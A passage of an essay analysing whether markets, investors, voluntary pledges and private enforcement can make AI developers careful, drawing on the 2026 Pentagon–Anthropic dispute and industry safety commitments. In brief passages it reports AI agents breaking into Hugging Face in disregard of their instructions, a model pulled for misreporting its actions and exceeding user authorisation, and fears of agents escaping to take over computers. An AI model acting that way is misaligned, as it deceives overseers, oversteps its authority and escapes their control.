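The campaign against apartheid in South Africa is a well-known attempt to apply this kind of pressure through investors. By the end of the 1980s about 150 educational institutions had sold their shares in companies that did business there, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*

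The economists Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan estimated how share prices reacted to ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008). They found that neither political pressure nor companies' own withdrawals had much discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, which were a small part of their business. They also suggested that the boycott mostly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries".

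This is fairly good evidence that partial withdrawal has little financial effect, but it doesn't show that compulsion works better. According to the Daily Bruin (2014), Welch said in a lecture that year that even the trade embargoes and lending restrictions in a 1986 US law had no statistically significant effect on indicators such as the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. Sam Appel, a student who heard him, thought divestment was a political tool rather than an economic one. If he is right, share prices are a poor measure of its effects. But a campaign that works by persuading legislators relies on a state, so it would not show that private assurance can work without one.

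Berk and van Binsbergen (2021) explain in *The Impact of Impact Investing* why selling shares has so little effect on a company. A seller has to find a buyer, and may have to accept a lower price. The lower price raises the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors, so it can afford fewer projects. The size of this effect depends on how much of the world's capital belongs to socially conscious investors, how large a part of the economy they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest of the market.

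Most shares move closely together, so other investors will buy, at almost no discount, the shares that objectors avoid. According to Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022), even on Berk and van Binsbergen's most optimistic estimates, socially conscious investors would need more than 80% of all investable wealth to change the cost of capital by more than 1%. The two economists also found no detectable effect on the cost of capital when companies joined or left the FTSE USA 4Good, a leading index of socially responsible companies.

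A change of this size would hardly matter to an AI developer. Even a full percentage point on $20 billion is $200 million a year, which is small next to a $100 billion market. Investors might have more influence if they avoided every large technology company at once, since these make up much of the stock market and are harder to replace. But to enforce a safety norm, they would have to avoid only the companies that break it.

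Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that investors keep their shares and vote them. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. If most investors care even slightly about the harm a company does, voting leads to the best outcome for society, while divestment and boycotts do so only if everyone cares a lot. If most investors are purely selfish, divestment and boycotts work better than voting, but neither approach generally leads to the best outcome.

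A little concern for strangers can be enough to make a shareholder vote against profit. Suppose a company could prevent $1 billion of harm to other people by giving up $600 million of profit. A shareholder who owns a ten-thousandth of the company would lose $60,000. If her vote decides the matter, she will support the proposal as long as she values preventing each dollar of harm at a hundredth of a cent or more. If she sells her shares instead, the buyer gets the vote and the harm continues.

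Using shareholder votes to change a company is more promising for AI than divestment, but it works only where outside shareholders can win a vote. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Investors who expect a careless company to win the race are also the most likely to buy its shares, so the most careless companies may have the fewest responsible shareholders.

### Buyers who would not join

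Criminals would not join a boycott of careless developers, because missing safeguards are part of what they want. They probably spend too little to fund the development of a frontier model, but they don't have to if other customers have already funded it.

A government is a more serious problem because it could pay the whole $20 billion by itself, which would defeat a boycott by everybody else. It might think falling behind a hostile country is more dangerous than a carelessly built AI system. It might also support a careless developer at home to avoid depending on a careful one abroad. Armed forces have similar reasons, and may also object to a supplier's limits on how they use the product.

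Other users do not have to buy anything, because some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), let anyone download the weights of many of their models. People who dislike a careful company's restrictions can run one of these open-weight models on their own computers and remove many of its safeguards with some extra training, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

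Buyers who join a boycott have little to withhold from a developer that gives its models away. In terms of the formula, the developer has already given up much of *M* and has to cover *F* from another source, perhaps a cloud business or a government. Free models also make it harder for other companies to impose restrictions, since customers who object can switch to a free model.

Open-weight models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones, which limits the danger they pose, just as a cheating developer is less dangerous when it is far behind. The lag could be short, since ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind. Open release has one advantage for enforcement, because anyone can test the model. Careful buyers could therefore learn a lot about its faults, even though they could not stop others from using it.

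### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, refused to accept one developer's limits. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California details the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the department used Claude, so it had to trust the department to follow them.

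In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI would make possible in surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so other suppliers would face the same demand.

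Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department or its partners. He also warned he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

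The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. WKNO's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours. This shows how quickly a rival could step in, but not that OpenAI accepted either use that Anthropic had refused.

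The US Department of War cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which suggests that replacing Claude was harder than Hegseth implied in his remark about other vendors.

Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Its executives estimated billions in lost business and damage to its reputation, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). These are the company's own estimates of possible losses, and they are weak evidence of what customers want, since a contractor that drops Claude to obey an order might have preferred to keep it.

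Investors kept funding Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A developer can evidently refuse a powerful customer and still raise a lot of money, although investors may have bought the shares for reasons unrelated to the company's safety limits.

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She blocked the wider measures but noted that the department was free to choose its AI supplier.

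In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that the law does not require a supplier to have hostile intentions, and that it was reasonable to fear Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also concluded the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The department can therefore exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, while Lin's ruling continues to block the broader ban.

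Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

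The department's defenders have a reasonable point about who should decide. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks an essential military supplier creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Many people would prefer elected governments to set the rules for autonomous weapons. That argument supports buying from another company, but it supports banning contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic much less strongly.

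The dispute was about how a customer could use a model, and nobody accused a developer of skipping a test, so it is only indirect evidence about racing. It still supports premise 5, because a very large buyer rejected a supplier's limits and had other suppliers available. The department also went beyond premise 5. A hold-out buyer normally just buys from a cheat, but the department tried to make other customers punish a company for keeping its limits.

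If every AI company had refused the same two uses, the department would have had no other vendor, but even that might not have helped, because Hegseth could still have tried to compel one of them. This also weakens the case for state enforcement, because the buyer that resisted the limits was a state, with powers that no private customer has.

### Do customers and recruits reward care?

Amodei believes that market pressure can also make companies more careful, in what he calls a "race to the top". His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

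Buyers who refuse careless products could support a careful developer even if most buyers are indifferent to safety. Suppose five developers share a market of $100 billion. Buyers who make up 20% of demand will buy only from a careful company, and everyone else chooses a careless product because it is slightly cheaper. If one developer is careful, it earns $20 billion, and the four careless ones split the rest evenly, also earning $20 billion each. The same minority of buyers would be far too small to bankrupt a careless developer.

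But the race to the top stops at one careful developer, because a second would have to share the $20 billion with the first and would lose half its income. With the other four developers still careless, the chance of at least one disaster would be 59%, using the risks from the earlier example. If half the market insisted on care, two or three developers would be careful. The last careless developer would change only if more than 80% of the market insisted on care.

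The example assumes that a careful developer loses customers and gains no advantage elsewhere. If careful companies got the best engineers, they might build better products and win over buyers who are indifferent to safety. Recruits may therefore have influence out of proportion to their numbers. But a careless company that expects to win the race may be able to outbid a careful one for staff.

Amodei admits a tension in his strategy, because a company that leads the field has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's approach leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which does more harm than good if even the best practices are inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they want Anthropic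 to hire them, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

The evidence for Amodei's claim is thin. He describes his own experience of hiring, but does not count the practices that rivals adopted or the sales that careless companies lost. OpenAI promised embedded evaluators in the same month as Anthropic, which fits his account, but it may have had reasons other than attracting recruits and customers. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They evidently cared about the outcome, but filing a brief is much easier than changing jobs.

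Surveys give some idea of what the public wants, but not of what it would pay for. Hadfield and Freedman report in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that nearly 70% of more than 1,500 American adults polled by Quinnipiac said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Someone can hold that view and still buy the cheaper product, as Miller's bakery customers do. According to a figure cited by Broccardo and colleagues, 38% of Americans were boycotting at least one company. Their boycotts covered many different companies and causes, and even if all of them had picked the same AI developer, it would have kept 62% of its customers.

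Large corporate customers may be the most useful buyers, because each spends enough to demand proof. A bank could refuse to buy any AI system without an independent audit and write that requirement into its contracts. Hadfield and Freedman argue that buyers cannot make purchases conditional on compliance until the law settles who is liable for harm. That seems too strong, since a private company can usually choose its suppliers on any lawful grounds, but clear liability would give the bank a stronger reason to insist on an audit. A developer that failed the audit could still sell to an army or publish its model for free.

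## What AI developers' voluntary pledges have achieved

AI developers may promise to be careful even when customers cannot force them to be. Since 2023 they have signed several joint pledges and made others individually, and these pledges are the most direct test of private assurance in AI. Rivals' confidence in a pledge depends on who it covers, who checks that signers keep it, what happens to signers that break it, and how easily a signer can leave.

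### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders test new models before release, protect model weights from theft, and report publicly what their models could and could not do. The commitments did not provide for an inspector or for penalties if a company broke them. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

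In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues used a detailed scoring scheme to check the 16 companies' public disclosures against the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies scored worst on the promise to protect model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero.

A company may protect its weights well without disclosing how, so a score of zero doesn't prove negligence. But a rival deciding whether to hold back can't take confidence from precautions it cannot see, so public disclosure is a sensible measure if the aim is assurance. The scores are weaker evidence of whether the pledge changed anybody's behaviour, because some of the leading companies were already asking outsiders to look for faults in their models before they promised to do so.

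In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more specific promise, and four more joined later. The signatories included developers from South Korea, France, the United Arab Emirates and China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 stating which levels of risk it considered intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those levels.

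Lily Stelling and colleagues found in late 2025 that 12 companies had published a framework. They scored the 12 on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Hardly any of the companies specified how capable a model would have to be before they paused development, although the signers had promised something close to this in Seoul.

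Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended vague early commitments by comparing them to the first version of a product, which a company releases quickly and improves with use. He thought that waiting for mature research could take decades. He suggested that critics ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

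The companies have revised their frameworks, but not always to make them stricter. Anthropic removed its promise to pause from the February 2026 version of its policy. A signer that can rewrite its own framework can avoid the pledge's constraints without withdrawing from it.

In March 2025 Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and published one some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. If this was a breach, it was easy to detect, because anyone could see that the report was missing. The deterrent was weak because the penalty amounted to some embarrassment.

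### Rivals agree to slow down

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 could not bind their companies, but their signatures showed that many people in rival companies wanted a joint slowdown. This does not establish whether the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma or some other game, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to a race.

In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its most advanced systems and wanted others to do the same, according to Infobae's *OpenAI estudia frenar sus sistemas de inteligencia artificial más avanzados* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expected voluntary pauses to become common until developers had shared safety limits.

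On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had become much faster since the summer. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for its instructions could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

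Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Current models are much more informative, so he believed that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic promised unilaterally to admit outside evaluators. Amodei also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and he wanted their governments to seek an understanding with China. He noted that, for legal reasons, companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination.

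Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported that Altman soon added that pacing did not mean stopping, and that companies could start without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI had begun to write a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run likely to make a model much more capable. Altman thought OpenAI needed government help mainly with international coordination, so he was more hopeful than Amodei about what companies could do alone.

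In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives could start a race to the bottom, but questioned whether the AI industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A leading company may find a general slowdown easier to accept, because its rivals would have less chance to overtake it.

Statements of support are poor evidence of restraint, even when several rivals make them at once. In the earlier assurance game, a developer does better if its rival is careful, even if it intends to cheat. A cheat therefore has the same reason as an honest developer to announce that it will be careful. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. Announcements still have some value, since people in laboratory versions of the game often coordinate better after they have talked. But a developer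 learns more from seeing a rival delay a product or accept an outside inspection, which a cheat would be reluctant to do.

### A standards body, an accord and a declaration

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a permanent body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Stan's outlet had not verified. The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but gave up on it when a draft presidential order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

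The new authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers on the brokers' behalf. But American law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. A broker expelled from FINRA can no longer deal with the public, while an AI developer expelled from the new authority could keep training models.

Meta is not among the three planners of the authority. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had already contrasted Meta with OpenAI in August, when OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. If Meta stays out, the authority will have a wealthy holdout from the start.

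Meta did sign a looser agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. The other signers were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX. On 3 December they met administration officials and agreed on some dates, according to CNA (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce a process for ensuring that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
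- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because outsiders will soon be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the companies will hire their own auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform.

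In November, six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten AI companies endorsed another pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and Canada's Cohere. They agreed to allow some independent testing, to give early warning of dangers and to shut systems down when something goes wrong. BetaKit reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

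| Pledge | Who is covered | Who checks | What a breach costs | How a signer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 companies | Outside researchers, from public information | Criticism | It stops complying |
| Seoul, 2024 | 20 companies, including some Chinese ones | Mostly the companies themselves | Criticism | It rewrites its own framework |
| Standards authority (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Auditors that the authority certifies | Not yet known | Probably by resigning |
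| White House accord, 2026 | Six American companies | Auditors and board committees that each company appoints | Criticism and official displeasure | It withdraws |
| Paris call, 2026 | Ten companies, without Google or Meta | Independent testers, to some extent | Not yet clear | It withdraws |

The pledges are weakest on penalties. American companies take some legal risk if they publicly promise one thing and secretly do another, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. But that risk comes from a public authority, and a company can avoid it by announcing that it has changed its mind.

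Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Suppose each of the six signers has a 95% chance of keeping its promises in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all six do so is 74% over one year and 54% over two. A breach matters less if the company is far behind the frontier, but most of the signers are not far behind.

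### Anthropic delays a training run

Amodei announced in his second essay, on 30 November, that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, which is how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

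Anthropic will wait longer to pretrain its next model if it is not satisfied in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects are continuing. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.

It will also try out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, but safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a regulator extend the wait.

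If a developer finished a new generation of models every three months, a 14-day wait would take up about 15% of the time between generations, a 60-day wait about two-thirds, and a 90-day wait nearly all of it. If only one company waited 90 days, it would barely be able to use each model to improve the next, while its rivals could do so from the first day. This may be why Anthropic is starting with 14 days.

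The six-week delay could also weaken Anthropic's competitive position. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead and its rivals did not slow down, it would lose nearly half its lead.

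### What the rivals did

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It must have trained them before Amodei's announcement, so the releases do not show how it responded to Anthropic's delay. A better test would be whether Google or OpenAI postponed its next training run, but neither has to tell anyone when that run begins.

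In September OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Mowshowitz suggested in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new models in its two most capable classes until the end of the year, unless OpenAI or someone else caught up.

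Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. This did not break a promise, because Anthropic had never accepted Mowshowitz's suggestion and Google's new models might have counted as catching up. But each company was deciding for itself what to hold back and when. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had kept launching top models after September, on the grounds that they had promised to moderate the pace but not to stop.

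### Can anyone confirm the delay?

The harshest criticism of the delay comes from the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, which points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Nobody appears to be checking the 14-day rule either, and Anthropic decides for itself where safety research ends and capability research begins. That line is hard to draw because a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful.

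The same post cites the best evidence that the delay was real. In a prospectus filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk under securities law, so even this critic believes that some delay occurred.

Anthropic's shares rose by 5% to 7% on the day the essay came out. The post treats this as evidence that investors did not regard the six-week delay as a cost, though it concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. The rise is weak evidence in any case, because investors had known about the delay for a month.

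A defender of Anthropic could cite an earlier and longer act of restraint. Amodei says the company held back its model Mythos from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. Outsiders could see part of that delay, because Anthropic announced in April that it considered the model too dangerous to release to the public.

A company also has selfish reasons for some of this care. A rival with stolen weights could skip years of expensive work, so Anthropic would want to protect its weights even if it didn't care about anyone else's safety. Chemical companies had a similar reason to prevent accidents at their own plants. Better alignment benefits everyone, but it also makes a model easier to sell. The delay is good evidence that a leading developer will give up some speed for security, but weaker evidence that it would do so if only others benefited.

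### OpenAI proposes a limit

OpenAI published its own statement on the same day, signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and relaxing the limit as safety techniques improve. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it, and that society should decide where to set the limit.

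According to InfoCom, the statement left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. It also gave no figure for the first threshold. Until that figure is set, nothing counts as breaking the rule, so no developer can show its rivals that it is complying.

The proposed measure, perplexity, might also leave a gap because it does not capture how much a model improves by reasoning through a problem step by step. A developer could stay within a limit on perplexity and still build a much more capable model, unless other tests caught it.

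### Amodei's case for a law

Amodei had asked for binding regulation before he proposed a slowdown. In June he wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic's plan at the time included fines that would be based on a company's worldwide revenue and increase with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

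By November he was willing to give up on voluntary pledges as a complete answer. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. His outline for legislation has five parts:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of training and using a frontier model internally, as well as of releasing it.
- A government agency or licensed private testers would examine models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones.
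- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- The waiting period of 60 to 90 days would apply to all of them.
- The authorities could stop the training or use of models that passed set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

Such a law would cover companies that had signed nothing, and it would impose serious penalties for breaches. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed that same week that there was no way forward without regulation. Companies rarely ask for limits on themselves, and their request is some evidence for premise 4, because the people running them are best placed to know what private arrangements can achieve.

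They also have something to gain. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that the costs are fixed, so large developers can absorb them and small ones cannot. For example, compliance costs of $200 million a year would add 1% to the costs of a developer that spends $20 billion, but 20% to those of one that spends $1 billion.

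Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not cover most of the small, customised models that Sacks wants to protect. The objection is stronger for a challenger trying to reach the frontier, which would have to pay for testers, evaluators and idle months before it had the income to cover them. But such a challenger can also cause a disaster, and exempting it because it is short of money would make it the careless fifth developer.

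Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, also suspects that the big developers want barriers they can define themselves. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, he raises the more practical objection that nobody can enforce a capability threshold until there is a way to measure capability. Amodei admits that the measures his plan needs are still in development. Any enforcer would face this problem, including the proposed standards authority.

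Critics had stronger grounds for attacking Anthropic in October, when it was promoting a much weaker bill in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, dismissed the bill as a bad joke. It would also have overridden some state laws, whereas the proposal in Amodei's November essay would leave states free to go further in most areas.

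This makes capture a real risk, but the danger may be as much a law that is too easy on Anthropic as one that is too hard on its competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded after an earlier attack by Sacks that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their worries. Amodei's sincerity would not rule out capture, because a sincere executive can still prefer rules that suit his company, though such rules can also be good ones.

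Others think his plan does too little. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law on the subject. Another proposal, the Frontier AI Act, would prevent states from making certain rules of their own for three years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes a Utah legislator who called that period "a lifetime in AI". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses in January and that their leaders have called for a bill. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto such a bill.

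## Can private enforcers reach those who never agreed?

The law that Amodei wants would cover developers that had not signed any agreement. A private body of developers, insurers and chipmakers might try to enforce its rules on them too, by stopping a hold-out's training run. Libertarian philosophers have argued for decades about whether a private body can rightfully enforce rules on people who never agreed to them, and whether it would still be private if it did.

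### Nozick's independents

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) begins with people living without a state. They hire protection agencies to defend their rights and settle disputes, and in each area one agency becomes dominant. A few people, whom Nozick calls independents, refuse to join and instead enforce their rights themselves. An independent might punish the wrong person, so he puts the agency's clients at risk even if he means no harm.

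Nozick thinks the agency may sometimes forbid a risky act instead of waiting for the harm and demanding damages, because nobody can compensate the dead, and people would live in fear of some harms even if they knew they would be paid for them. The people made safer by a ban owe compensation if it stops someone from doing an ordinary activity that is a serious loss to go without, but not if it stops someone from playing Russian roulette on strangers. For example, if the agency bans someone with epilepsy from driving because they might have a seizure at the wheel, the people who gain safety owe that person something, such as the extra cost of taxis.

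The agency's cheapest way to compensate independents is to protect them too. It then decides who may use force in its area and protects everyone who lives there. Nozick argues that this makes it a minimal state, and that it has become one without violating anybody's rights.

A body that stopped a hold-out's training run would be on the same path. If training a frontier model is more like driving than playing Russian roulette, the body owes the hold-out compensation. It probably doesn't owe the billions the hold-out hoped to gain by skipping a test, because Nozick's compensation covers only how much worse off the ban leaves the hold-out than it would be in a normal situation. If every member has to test, the body could perhaps compensate the hold-out by testing its model for free. But the body would then be setting rules for every developer within reach and providing a service to all of them,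 members or not, which would make it much like a small state for AI.

Nozick does not say how small a risk has to be before nobody may forbid it, so the dispute over who estimates the risk, which undermined apocalypse insurance, arises here too. He also holds that nobody may forbid an act that would lead to harm only if the person later decided to do wrong, unless the act is already part of a plan to do that wrong. Under this rule, the body could stop a training run if the system might escape during training, but not if the only danger came from a later decision to misuse it. The first kind of danger is plausible, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its agents.

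The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard rejected the whole argument in 1977. He thought force was justified only against actual or clearly imminent aggression, and that if people may use it against mere risk, there is no limit to whom they may stop. He also thought that one fervent anarchist who would not accept the agency's rule for any payment would be enough to defeat Nozick's scheme. The founder of a hold-out company might be such a person if they believe that delay will lead to deaths.

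Rothbard's rule works tolerably well when a court can repair the harm afterwards, but badly for a worldwide disaster, because the danger may not look imminent until it is too late to act. His worry about who judges the risk is much more convincing, since the judges would include the hold-out's competitors.

Nozick's agency is also already stronger than the independents, an advantage the AI body lacks. A cloud company can cancel the contract if the hold-out rents its computers. But if the hold-out owns them, the body could stop the run only by breaking in or sabotaging the machines, which is a crime wherever a state exists, so it would have to ask a court or a government to act.

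### Enforcers who can also collude

If the body did have enough power, it might struggle to use it only against outlaws. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that protection agencies in a stateless society would have this problem. The agencies need a way to settle disputes between their clients and to deal with an outlaw agency that ignores every verdict. If they can't cooperate, they fight or the outlaw wins. If they cooperate well enough to shut the outlaw out, they can use the same means to shut out a new competitor or punish a member that cuts its prices, which makes them a government that nobody chose.

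AI developers would face the same temptation. If five careful developers share a market of $100 billion equally, each earns $20 billion. If a careful sixth joined them, each share would fall to $16.7 billion, so each of the five would gain $3.3 billion by declaring the newcomer unsafe. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the declaration was honest, because much of the evidence about a model's safety is secret.

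David Friedman, an economist who defends stateless order, thinks the danger depends on how many agencies there are. In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), he wrote that two or three agencies might manage such a conspiracy, but 10,000 could not, because customers would leave any group that began to act like a government. The number of frontier developers is much closer to three than to 10,000.

Bryan Caplan and Edward Stringham replied to Cowen in 2003 that he had confused two kinds of cooperation. Some cooperation is self-enforcing. For example, a bank stays in a payment network without being threatened because it would lose customers by leaving. Price-fixing isn't self-enforcing, because each member gains by undercutting the rest. Firms may therefore be able to cooperate on a shared network without being able to collude on prices. As evidence, Caplan and Stringham cite how network industries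 behaved before and after antitrust law.

This is close to the distinction between an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, and it helps protection agencies more than AI safety. An agency that ignores verdicts is a bad business partner, so others avoid it for their own sake. A careless AI developer, however, may pay all its bills on time. A chipmaker that refuses its order gives up money to protect strangers, and would prefer that another supplier refuse instead. By Caplan and Stringham's own reasoning, such a boycott is as fragile as a price-fixing cartel, so their reply makes the enforcement body less frightening mainly because it implies that the body would be less effective.

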